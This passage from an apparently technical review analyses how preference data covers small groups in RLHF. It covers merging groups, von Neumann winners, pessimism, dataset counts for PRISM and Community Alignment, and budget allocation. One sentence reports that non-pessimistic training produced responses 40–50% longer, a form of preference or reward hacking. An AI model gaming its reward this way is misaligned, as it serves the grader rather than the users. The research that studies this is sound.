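A cruder way to share data is to treat two groups as one. In the running example, both groups value B at 0.7, so merging their comparisons would leave B's estimate correct and cut the minority's width from 0.5 to 0.047. But the merged estimate for A would be about 0.80, more than twice the minority's true value of 0.35, which is why a learner that ignores the group labels ranks A first.

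The trade-off has a simple form if the illustrative widths stand in for standard errors. Suppose the minority compared a response with the reference $n$ times, the majority did so $n'$ times, and the groups' true rewards for it differ by $D$. Fitting the minority alone gives a mean squared error of $1/n$. Merging reduces the random part to $1/(n+n')$ but pulls the estimate toward the majority by a fraction $n'/(n+n')$ of the difference. Merging gives the minority the smaller error when

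$$D<\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1{n'}}.$$

| Minority comparisons | Error if fitted alone | Largest difference at which merging with 450 majority comparisons helps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.21 |
| 96 | 0.102 | 0.11 |
| 450 | 0.047 | 0.07 |

The less data a group has, the more it can differ from a partner group and still benefit from merging their data. But the right-hand side of the inequality is also the standard error of the difference between the two groups' separate estimates. A group near the threshold therefore differs from its partner by only about one standard error, which is too little to tell from the data whether merging would help or harm. If merging does harm, the merged confidence interval won't show it, because the interval is narrow and doesn't account for the bias toward the majority.

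Splitting a group has the opposite effects. If the minority were split into two halves with two comparisons of B each, the width for B would rise from 0.5 to 0.71 in both. By the same inequality, the split would help only if the halves' rewards for B differed by more than 1. Under the egalitarian rule, it would also add another group that might be the worst off.

Park and colleagues analyze merging when the groups are unlabeled. Their second method sorts people into a chosen number of clusters, fits one reward function to each cluster, and puts each person in the cluster whose reward function makes that person's answers most probable. The bound on the total loss has a variance term proportional to the number of clusters and a bias term that grows with the mismatch between people and their clusters. They measure the mismatch as the largest difference, over all reward functions in the model,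 between the average log-likelihood of a person's answers and that of the cluster's answers. Adding clusters reduces this mismatch, and therefore the bias, but increases the variance.

Learning the clusters from the data gives a weaker guarantee than using known labels. The loss from the variance term shrinks only like the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Park and colleagues also have to give up pessimism, because they don't know which cluster a person belongs to and would need a confidence set for every possible clustering. They assume instead that the data cover every policy for every person, not just the target policy. That condition is least likely to hold for a person with thin data.

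*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) makes a similar distinction for learning from numerical rewards, using a model of how strongly the values of different tasks vary together. If every task has a component of its own, Guo finds a "target-information bottleneck" that data from other tasks cannot remove. If all tasks share one function, pooling their data makes the estimate more precise for all of them.

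The bottleneck sets in quickly. Suppose that before seeing any data, the learner gives the minority's reward for B a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the majority's reward. Even if the majority's reward were known exactly, the minority's would keep a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 0.44. In the illustrative units, about five minority comparisons would reduce the uncertainty as much without any majority data. At a correlation of 0.99, it would take about 50.

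Guo also proposes choosing which tasks to borrow from by how well they predict the target task's data, and warns that similar inputs do not make two tasks compatible. In preference data, two groups can write much the same prompts and want different answers. But this selection method needs data from the small group, and B's four comparisons are hardly enough to test predictions on.

### Predicting a group from its description

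Some methods replace part of the small group's data with other information about the group. According to Zhong and colleagues, Lee, Sun and Liu (2026) model low-rank interactions between a user's context and the features of prompts and responses. The simplest model of this kind gives a user with context $z$ the reward $z^\top A\,\phi(s,a)$, where $A$ is a low-rank matrix estimated from all the data. The context determines the user's position in the shared space, so the model can predict rewards even for a group that has supplied no comparisons.

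This removes the need for the group's own comparisons by assuming that the group's description contains the information those comparisons would have provided. For example, if a dataset records only people's language, and the majority and the minority speak the same one, the model must give both groups the same reward function even if their preferences differ. The other groups' descriptions also have to vary in the ways that set the small group apart, or the data will not determine the part of $A$ that applies to the small group.

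Personalized reward models let other people's data replace only part of a person's own. Liu and colleagues (2025) build such models with shared low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to a network's weights instead of the weights themselves. People who share part of the correction all contribute data for fitting that part, but the personal part still depends on each person's own comparisons, as $\alpha_m$ does in the linear model.

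A developer could borrow from other groups and then check the result against a few of the small group's comparisons, but this check may need far more data than the small group has. In the running example, the wrong shared space led to an estimate of 0.28 for the minority's reward for B, when the true value was 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate implies that B wins 57% of its contests with the reference, while the true rate is 67%. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 190 minority comparisons of B to detect this error 80% of the time, and the minority has only four.

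## What coverage is needed when preferences fit no reward score?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per response explains all of a group's answers. This rules out cyclic preferences, because if X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X scores above Z. Psychologists have observed people whose preferences do form cycles. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that the single-score assumption is least plausible when the answers come from a diverse population.

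### A cycle and a mix that nothing beats

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose one member ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. If they answer equally often, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each result implies a reward difference of log 2, or 0.69. The differences around a cycle must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08, so no rewards fit. The closest fit gives all three responses the same reward, and so an even chance in every comparison.

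A response's margin over another is the probability that it wins their comparison minus the probability that it loses. A policy that always chooses the same response here loses to some other response by a margin of 1/3. A policy that chooses each response a third of the time has an average margin of zero against every response. This makes it a von Neumann winner, a random mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. A von Neumann winner always exists because the margins define a two-player zero-sum game whose value is zero.

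In a three-way cycle, the von Neumann winner chooses each response in proportion to the margin between the other two. If X beats Y by 0.6 and the other two margins are each 0.2, it chooses Z 60% of the time and X and Y 20% each. How often the policy should choose X therefore depends on comparisons of Y with Z.

### One matrix per group

Zhong and colleagues propose a second algorithm for this setting, which assumes a finite list of prompts and responses. For each prompt, the learner gives every group a matrix of observed margins: wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, or zero if the group never compared the pair. It then averages the groups' matrices with equal weight, however many comparisons each group supplied. From the entry for responses $a$ and $a'$ it subtracts the penalty

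$$B(a,a')=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4MSA^2/\delta)}{\max\{1,\ \min_m n_m(a,a')\}}},$$

where $S$ is the number of prompts, $A$ the number of responses, $\delta$ the failure probability and $n_m(a,a')$ the number of times group $m$ compared the pair on that prompt. Linear programming then finds the mix with the best worst-case margin in the reduced matrix.

The averaging resembles the utilitarian rule. Zhong and colleagues show that the two agree for one or two groups if the Bradley–Terry model holds. With three groups they can differ, because a margin cannot exceed 1 no matter how strong the preference is. Suppose two groups value X above Y by 1 each and a third values Y above X by 2.5. The utilitarian rule picks Y, but the average margin is 0.025 in favor of X.

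The penalty depends on the smallest count across the groups. If the majority compared a pair 450 times and the minority 4 times, the count term is $1/\sqrt4=0.5$, the same as if each group had compared it only 4 times. With two groups, one prompt, three responses and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm multiplies this by 3.8, giving a penalty of 1.91. Margins lie between −1 and 1, so a penalty this large removes almost everything the data showed about the pair.

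The minimum enters in the same way as the maximum did under the utilitarian rule. The proof first bounds the error of the averaged matrix by the average of the groups' errors, which gives a count term of 0.274, and then replaces every group's error with the largest. If the groups answer independently, their errors also partly cancel, and the count term falls to

$$\frac1M\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^M\frac1{n_m}}=\frac12\sqrt{\frac1{450}+\frac14}\approx 0.25 .$$

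The paper does not include this refinement, but it follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of independent bounded quantities. This bound concerns only the average, so it does not need to be enlarged as a joint confidence set does.

The difference is much larger with many groups. Suppose 99 groups compared a pair 450 times each and a hundredth group never compared it. The learner records the missing margin as 0. Its true value lies between −1 and 1, so the missing margin can shift the average by at most 0.01. Adding the random error of the other 99 groups gives a total allowance of about 0.03, while the published penalty for this pair is 4.7.

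### Covering every opponent

Let $p^*$ be the von Neumann winner of the true averaged margins. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned mix has an average margin of at least $-\varepsilon$ against every opponent, meaning every other mix of responses, where

$$\varepsilon = 8A\log(4MSA^2/\delta)\,\sqrt{\kappa/n}$$

and $n$ is the number of comparisons per group. The coverage ratio $\kappa$, which Zhong and colleagues also write as $C^*$, is

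$$\kappa=\max_{\nu,\,s,\,a\neq a'}\frac{d_s^{\,p^*,\nu}(a,a')}{\rho(s)\,d_s^{\,g}(a,a')}.$$

The numerator is the probability that responses $a$ and $a'$ are compared when $p^*$ plays an opponent $\nu$ on prompt $s$. The denominator is the probability that a comparison in the data is of that pair on that prompt. If the target is a single response, $\kappa$ is at least $A-1$, because the data must compare the target with each of the other responses. If all prompts are equally common, $\kappa$ is also proportional to the number of prompts, so 1,000 prompts with ten responses each would make $\kappa$ at least 9,000.

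The data must cover the target policy against every possible opponent, a condition called unilateral coverage. A pessimistic reward learner needs coverage of the target policy alone, but a margin always compares the target with an opponent. If the data contain no comparison between the target and some response, that response might beat the target every time.

Because the penalty uses the smallest count across groups, the coverage requirement applies to every group. The theorem again assumes that all groups share a sampling distribution. If one group instead compared only X with Y and another only Y with Z, the smallest count for every pair would be zero, and the algorithm would treat all the pairs as unobserved.

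The running example shows how much less can be inferred from the data without a reward model. Both groups compared each of A and B with the reference response, but neither compared A with B. The table assumes that the observed margins equal the true ones and uses the same penalty settings as above.

| Pair | Majority comparisons | Minority comparisons | True average margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
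| A over the reference | 450 | 96 | 0.298 | 0.39 |
| B over the reference | 450 | 4 | 0.336 | 1.91 |
| B over A | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 3.81 |

B beats both alternatives, so it is the von Neumann winner, but the algorithm chooses the reference 71% of the time and B only 29%. As the number of comparisons with the reference grows without limit, the reference's share rises to 99%, although both groups rank it last. Those comparisons determine that the reference loses to B by 0.336, but A or B could still lose to the other by any amount, so the reference has the best guaranteed margin.

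With rewards, comparing A and B each with the reference would determine their order. With separate margins, data on one pair give no information about another, so only direct comparisons of A with B can determine their order. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

### Why the ratio may be enormous for language models

A developer can recover some of this carry-over by training a model that reads two responses together and predicts which is preferred. Ye and colleagues trained pairwise models of this kind and Bradley–Terry reward models from the same data and base models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base, the pairwise model picked the better response 94.8% of the time on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test set for preference models, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. The two models' scores on chat and safety were within two points of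 each other. This is evidence that pairwise models can generalize well, but only weak evidence that preferences contain cycles, because reading the responses side by side may help even when preferences follow a score.

Their guarantee for learning from stored data covers such models. For a single source of preferences and a KL penalty for leaving the initial model, the loss is at most $4\beta\sqrt{\mathcal C/n}$, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the model class. The coefficient $\mathcal C$ compares a preference model's squared error on contests between the target policy and an opponent with its error on the recorded pairs. The requirement is again unilateral, because $\mathcal C$ takes the worst case over all opponents.

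Ye and colleagues expect this coefficient to "explode" in practice. They cite an earlier RLHF project in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the initial model exceeded $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. They also treated a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the source of data for aligning a 2-billion-parameter one, and found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two over 15,000 prompts. They conclude that a stored dataset is unlikely to be enough to find the optimal policy, and they turn to methods that gather new comparisons during training.

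These figures bear most directly on $\kappa$, which counts exact responses. The same pair of long responses will rarely recur in any dataset, so a matrix of observed pairs is impractical for free-form text. The figures are less conclusive about $\mathcal C$, which depends on prediction error, because a preference model can learn to judge how two models' texts differ even if those texts never match word for word. Ye and colleagues did not estimate $\mathcal C$.

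### Limiting the opponent

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, trace the trouble to the opponent's freedom. In their example, response 1 always beats response 2, and nobody has compared response 3 with anything. A pessimistic reward learner would give response 3 a low score and avoid it. In the preference game, the opponent can play response 3, and in the worst case response 3 beats everything. The learner's best defense is to play it too, so the pessimistic solution chooses response 3 half of the time. If response 1 in fact always beats response 3, it wins 75% of its contests against this mix. (The paper gives a formula that implies 100%, because it counts response 1 as beating itself.)

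Their remedy is a restricted game, in which the opponent may use only policies that the data cover. For a constant $C$, a set of policies is covered if the mean squared difference between any two plausible preference functions on contests between those policies is at most $C$ times their mean squared difference on the data. The set includes every policy that makes no response more than $\sqrt C$ times as likely as it was in the data. In the example, the opponent can no longer play response 3, and the learner always chooses response 1.

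For every covered policy $\pi$, the learned policy beats it with probability at least

$$\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the average disagreement between plausible preference functions on the data. A larger $C$ admits more opponents and weakens the guarantee. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guaranteed win rate is 37%.

The restricted game needs much less data because its guarantee is weaker. If a small group's favorite response is missing from the data, the learner no longer has to guard against it and has no reason to choose it. Gupta and colleagues study one source of preferences. Extending their idea to several groups would require deciding which responses the opponent may use, which they do not discuss. If the opponent could use only responses that every group had judged, the group with the narrowest data would limit which responses the guarantee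 covers. The bound on a missing group's influence suggests a milder rule that keeps a response in the game even if some groups have not judged it, and allows an extra error of up to $1/M$ for each of those groups.

The restriction also assumes that both responses in each recorded pair are drawn independently from one policy, which would mean that A and B are sometimes compared. In the running example they never are, although both appear in the data. A developer could limit the opponent in that example to the reference. With enough comparisons, the learner would then choose B, which beats the reference by more than A does, but it would have no guarantee about how B performs against A.

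The experiments give stronger support for pessimism than for the restriction. In simulations with three responses, one of them rarely sampled, the restricted version did consistently well when the rare response was poor. When the rare response was good, a learner without pessimism sometimes did better from a few comparisons. For language models, Gupta and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty on the opponent for departing from the policy that generated the data. They set the penalty's weight to zero in their summarization and dialogue runs because the data and reference policies were similar, so these runs did not test the restriction separately. Their pessimistic methods mostly beat the plain ones according to an automated judge, and on the dialogue task two of the plain methods ended up with responses 40–50% longer.

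### Pooling when one group has twice the data

Zhong and colleagues test their pairwise algorithm on one prompt, three responses and two groups. Group 1 values the responses at 1, 0.1 and 0, and group 2 values them at 0.2, 1 and 0. Each group spreads its comparisons evenly over the three pairs, but group 2 supplies twice as many. Group 1's total ranges from 400 to 4,000 comparisons, with 500 repetitions at each size.

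With equal weights, the first response beats the second by 0.021 and the third by 0.281. A learner that pools all the comparisons gives group 2 double weight and settles on the second response, so its loss stays at 0.021 however much data it gets. The group-by-group algorithm's loss falls toward zero.

Pooling fails here because it weights the groups wrongly. Equal group weights would give the right answer, although they did not fix pooling in the reward simulation. The difference is that a single matrix of margins can represent the average of any groups' margins. If group 2 had twice as many members and the developer wanted each person to count equally, the second response would be the correct choice.

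The penalty also slows learning. At the largest sample it is about 0.104, five times the margin between the first two responses. Even with perfectly accurate estimates, the learner would choose the first response 60% of the time and the second 40%, for a loss of 0.008. Zhong and colleagues find that a penalty half as large would still have covered the true margins in at least 99.4% of repetitions. Their theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size, since its $\varepsilon$ is about 4.8 and no margin can be below −1. Bringing $\varepsilon$ under 1 would take more than 90,000 comparisons per group.

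The simulated answers come from a Bradley–Terry model, so they contain no cycles, and both groups cover all three pairs evenly. The experiment therefore doesn't test the preferences that motivate the algorithm or the uneven coverage that its minimum count penalizes. Cycles would also weaken the algorithm's guarantee. When each group's preferences are transitive, Zhong and colleagues prove that the learned mix's probability of choosing a response that every group likes less than some other one shrinks like the fourth root of $1/n$. If all groups share a cycle, they all like each response in it less than some other one, and the von Neumann winner must still be a mix of those responses.

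## Do real preference datasets cover what small groups prefer?

The minority in the running example made only 100 comparisons, and just 4 of them included the response it liked best. Real groups can also have too few comparisons, or too few that include the responses they prefer. We can roughly count how many comparisons some groups supplied to public datasets, and one large study examined whether the responses people choose between include the kinds that many of them want.

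### Counting comparisons by group

Counting each group's comparisons requires group labels, which much public data lacks. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, most of them made by 28 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the data does not show who made which choice. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the finest grouping that each dataset supports. For ValuePrism, a collection of 31,000 situations with the values they involve, the finest grouping is the whole population. Other datasets record one attribute and omit another. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares eight sets of human ratings and lists no ethnicity for one of the largest, D3, whose 4,309 raters live in 21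 countries.

PRISM and Community Alignment link every comparison to a profile of the person who made it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 talked with 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the best-scoring model, which gave two answers to each later message. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 27,172 scored sets of answers, and each set counts as one comparison here. Participants from the US and the UK made up 42% of the total. There were 762 non-religious participants, 487 Christians, 31 Muslims, 5 Hindus and 4 Sikhs.

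Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is larger than PRISM, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in India (1,192), Brazil (703), the US (672), Italy (531) and France (505). Annotators chose the best of four responses and made a median of 67 comparisons each, versus 19 in PRISM.

The comparison counts in the table are estimates, each equal to the group's number of people times the dataset's average number of comparisons per person (18.1 for PRISM and 64.8 for Community Alignment).

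| Dataset | Group | People | Estimated comparisons | 1/√count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Non-religious | 762 | 13,800 | 0.009 |
| PRISM | Muslim | 31 | 560 | 0.042 |
| PRISM | Sikh | 4 | 72 | 0.117 |
| Community Alignment | India | 1,192 | 77,200 | 0.004 |
| Community Alignment | France | 505 | 32,700 | 0.006 |
| Community Alignment | Indigenous Brazilians | about 2 | 130 | 0.088 |

The last column is nearly 14 times as large for PRISM's smallest named religious group as for its largest. It varies much less across countries in Community Alignment, but groups within a country can still be tiny.

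Developers can even out the counts for groups they choose in advance. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, in which participants send each message to two anonymous models and pick the better one. Each of its 22 demographic strata has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so 1/√count only ranges from 0.019 to 0.023. Other divisions of HUMAINE data are less even. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another, so 1/√count is 0.008 for the first and 0.027 for the second.

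### Why a large count can mean little

These figures count comparisons but don't measure coverage. The value 1/√count equals the illustrative width from earlier sections only if all of a group's comparisons measure the one reward difference that matters, and in practice they are spread over many. The HUMAINE votes cover 15 models, which form 105 pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, the group with 1,392 votes would have about 13 per pair and a width of 0.27 for each pair, compared with 0.09 for the group with 14,266 votes. The analysis uses only 15 of the leaderboard's 33 models because each group's comparisons must be sufficiently connected, which is a practical version of the condition that Zhu and colleagues state for a single prompt.

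In PRISM, only the 8,011 opening turns, 29% of all turns, compare different models. The rest compare two samples from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that these samples are more alike in style and content and receive closer scores. The 31 Muslim participants therefore made only about 170 comparisons between models.

Recruitment also excludes some people altogether. Both projects screened annotators for English, so neither has preferences from people who speak none, even though 66% of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the Community Alignment software. Larger collections exist in other languages. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that had gathered 250,000 preference votes by February 2026, with about 89% of its data in French.

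Synthetic data can raise the number of comparisons without adding people. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into roughly 500,000 comparisons. That is about 25,000 per country, or a 1/√count of 0.006. But each country's comparisons are still based on 100 people's answers to 41 groups of survey questions. A language model inferred which response each person would prefer, without anyone asking them.

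Agarwal and colleagues show that the conversion preserves much of the survey's signal. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the synthetic comparisons and 89% of the time using the original answers. The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether the trained models' responses or those of baseline models were more typical of their country's values. Evaluators found the trained models more representative. This is evidence that the data contain a cultural signal, but it doesn't show that the survey respondents would have made the choices attributed to them.

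### Do the compared responses include what people want?

Zhang and colleagues measured what people prefer before looking at what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries, matching the national population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the US. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each.

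Zhang and colleagues picked three of the four responses to span one dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

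A participant's score on each dimension is the average over their chosen responses, where a secular-rational or self-expression response counts as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. In all five countries, the scores centered on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. The countries looked much alike, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. This is a problem for a learner that treats each country as a group with one reward function.

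The models varied much less. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each. A GPT-4o judge, which agreed with hand labels 80–91% of the time, compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of the participants' scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

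The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama response, so the 41% figure does not mean that the other 59% disliked what models write. Americans picked that response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so many sets had two responses of that kind and one of the opposite kind. When they included it, scores shifted toward self-expression, but a substantial part of each country's sample stayed on the survival side. Typical model responses are therefore popular, especially in the US, but they leave out a kind of response that many people choose when it is offered.

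The candidate responses in preference datasets usually come from sampling a model several times independently. Averaged over the models, a set of four such responses contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. The paper's text gives the share of sets lacking such a response as 60–80%, but these averages imply 85% for traditional responses and 70% for survival responses. More randomness in the sampling did not reliably raise these percentages.

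As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output. With this method, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60% and the share with a survival response rose to 53%, although the instruction names neither value.

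As a rough calculation, suppose a group makes 560 comparisons and learns its reward for traditional responses only from sets that contain one. If 15% of the sets contain one, the group learns from 84 sets and the illustrative width is 0.109. If 60% do, it learns from 336 sets and the width is 0.055. Changing the candidates halves the width, as would collecting four times as many comparisons.

### Same sample size, different candidates

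The survey shows that candidate responses are uniform, and a separate experiment tests whether this harms learning. Zhang and colleagues took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 608 for testing, and built three datasets that differ only in their candidate responses. The candidates came from Llama 3.3 70B sampled independently, from the 21 models in the original PRISM data, or from Llama 3.3 70B with negatively correlated sampling. A judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value. All three datasets use the same judge and number of prompts, so differences in the outcome are not due to sample size.

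The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each figure is how often the judge found that the trained model expressed the value better than the original did, so 0.5 means no change.

| Value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, original PRISM responses | One model, negatively correlated |
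|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Survival | 0.509 | 0.616 | 0.808 |
| Self-expression | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |
| Secular-rational | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.701 |

Varied candidates helped with all four values, including the two that models already favor. Zhang and colleagues also tried a larger model, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, reinforcement learning with the judge as the reward, and putting ten examples in the prompt. For traditional and survival values, the fine-tuned models reached win rates between 0.70 and 0.88 with varied candidates.

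Two claims in the paper are too strong. It says that existing methods fail to learn these values from the original PRISM responses, but fine-tuned models reached 0.60–0.65 for survival values, well above chance given standard errors of about 0.01. It also says that varied candidates improved every method for every value, but with ten examples in the prompt, the smaller model expressed survival values less often with varied candidates (0.428) than with the PRISM responses (0.494).

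The reinforcement learning results are also harder to interpret than the DPO results. Zhang and colleagues had to use a stronger KL penalty in many of the runs on independently sampled data, because the models otherwise collapsed into refusals. Some of the gap between datasets may therefore come from the penalty.

More data might not have closed the gap for DPO. If 15% of the training sets contained a traditional response, about 800 sets would have one, more than enough to estimate a single reward difference in the linear model. But DPO on one model's independent samples left the win rate for traditional values at 0.489. The 15% comes from different prompts, so the true share may be lower. When no response in a set expresses the value, the judge reports ties and the choice is arbitrary, so most of the training signal may have been noise. A guarantee for the best-fitting reward function also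 does not ensure that a particular training run will find it.

The preferences in this experiment come from a judge that consistently favors one value, not from people. Members of a real group disagree with each other, so their choices would be noisier. The experiment shows what uniform candidates fail to reveal, but it doesn't measure how much any particular group loses.

Kirk and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the 21 models fixed and changing the sample of people. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants from the representative US and UK samples, let each group pick the model with its highest average rating, and measured how the rest of the population rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. In the US sample, models chosen by 100 white participants suited the whole population better than those chosen by 100 representative participants,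 but they suited non-white participants worse.

The same noise affects comparisons between groups. Kirk and colleagues report that Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall. But PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia, and even random samples of 100 people gave very different rankings of the top ten models, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

Community Alignment combines the remedies by giving each person more comparisons and more varied candidates. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of the candidates, with three varied responses and one default in the first turn and four varied ones in later turns. The responses therefore cover only the range that one model produces when asked for diverse values. The coverage figures measure only the Inglehart–Welzel values, so they don't show whether the responses include what, say, older Indians or Indigenous Brazilians would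 want. The prepared prompts avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, so comparisons on these subjects can only come from prompts that annotators wrote.

### Measuring reward models by group

Coverage could be tested directly by fitting a reward model to some of a group's comparisons and checking how often it predicts the rest, but small groups have few comparisons to test on. If a developer set aside a fifth of the Muslim participants' comparisons in PRISM, about 112, and the model predicted 65% of them correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 74%. The true uncertainty is larger because all the comparisons came from only 31 people.

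High accuracy on held-out comparisons would not prove good coverage, because those comparisons come from the same narrow range of responses as the training data. A reward model could accurately predict choices between two secular responses and still have no basis for scoring a traditional one. A useful test would collect the group's choices between kinds of responses that the training data lacks.

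Some published breakdowns by group measure how a reward model scores answers to questions about each group, not how well it predicts what members of that group prefer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tests reward models on BBQ, a set of questions designed to detect social stereotypes. For questions about nationality, one model gave its highest reward to the correct answer 33% of the time when the question concerned Asian people and 55% when it concerned Italians. The differences across all groups were statistically significant, which is evidence that the model performs worse on questions about some groups than others.

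### What estimating a coverage coefficient would take

Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compute $C_m$ for the groups in their data. Both released the responses along with an identifier for each annotator, so an analyst could estimate it without new answers from people. This would involve choosing a network to supply the features, passing each group's compared responses through it, and computing $\Sigma_m$.

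Small groups have fewer comparisons than features. The 31 Muslim participants in PRISM made about 166 opening comparisons, each giving at most three independent differences among four responses, and about 396 later comparisons, each giving one. The total is at most 900 independent differences. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma_m$ is zero in at least 3,196 directions, and $C_m$ is infinite unless the target policy's average feature vector $\bar\phi$ has no component in any of them.

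Adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, as Zhu and colleagues do, makes the coefficient finite but heavily dependent on $\lambda$. If the part of $\bar\phi$ in the unseen directions has length $a$, the coefficient is at least $a/\sqrt\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ four times as large can halve it. With $\lambda=1/n_m$, the illustrative width $C_m/\sqrt{n_m}$ can't fall below $a$, however many more comparisons of the same kind the group makes. Subtracting a reference vector, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, and then reporting $a$ itself for each group would be more informative. Projecting the features onto a few dimensions would also give a finite number, but this assumes that the discarded dimensions don't matter to the group.

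Another problem is that the target policy depends on the true rewards, which the data are supposed to reveal. An analyst could instead compute the coefficient for several candidate policies, including one that gives traditional responses and one that gives the default model's responses. If a group prefers the first policy but its data cover the second much better, it is in the same position as the minority in the running example. The candidates should all answer the same prompts, chosen to match those the trained model will receive. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that topics varied somewhat with identity. For example, Black participants asked about climate change less often than white participants did.

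Community Alignment avoids some of this difficulty because at least 10 people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. Groups that judged the same sets in the same proportions have the same $\Sigma_m$ on that part of the data, so their widths there can differ only because of the number of comparisons.

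## How should comparisons be collected from small groups?

A developer who is still gathering data can decide how many comparisons each group makes, which responses it compares and who answers for it. The width $C_m/\sqrt{n_m}$, which earlier sections used to judge existing data, can also help with planning. Given a budget of $N$ comparisons, the developer can choose each group's count $n_m$ to minimize the bound for the chosen welfare rule.

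### Dividing a budget between groups

Under the egalitarian rule, the bound is the largest width. If one group's width exceeds the others', moving comparisons to that group lowers the bound. The best split therefore makes all widths equal, which requires $n_m$ to be proportional to $C_m^2$.

Under the utilitarian rule with welfare weights $\lambda_m$, the bound is the weighted sum of the widths, $\sum_m\lambda_m C_m/\sqrt{n_m}$. One more comparison from group $m$ lowers this sum by about $\lambda_m C_m/(2n_m^{3/2})$. When comparisons are split optimally across groups, this reduction is the same for every group, so $n_m$ is proportional to $(\lambda_m C_m)^{2/3}$. The Nash rule gives the same formula to first order, with the reciprocal of the group's value in place of $\lambda_m$.

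If the groups' errors are independent, a developer who cares about the typical error should minimize the variance $\sum_m\lambda_m^2C_m^2/n_m$. By the same argument, $n_m$ should then be proportional to $\lambda_m C_m$, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation.

The table applies these formulas to a budget of 1,000, equal welfare weights, and coefficients of 1 for the majority and 3 for the minority.

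| Basis of the split | Majority / minority | Largest width | Average width | Average, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares of 90% and 10% | 900 / 100 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.151 |
| Equal numbers | 500 / 500 | 0.134 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
| Egalitarian rule | 100 / 900 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Summed widths | 325 / 675 | 0.115 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Independent errors | 250 / 750 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.063 |

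Choosing the wrong formula among the last three raises the bound by at most 17% here, while sampling in proportion to population doubles or triples it. Under the published theorem of Zhong and colleagues, equal numbers of comparisons from each group would be the best choice whatever the coefficients, because the theorem pairs the largest coefficient with the smallest sample. With equal numbers, reducing the largest width to 0.1 would take a budget of 1,800 comparisons.

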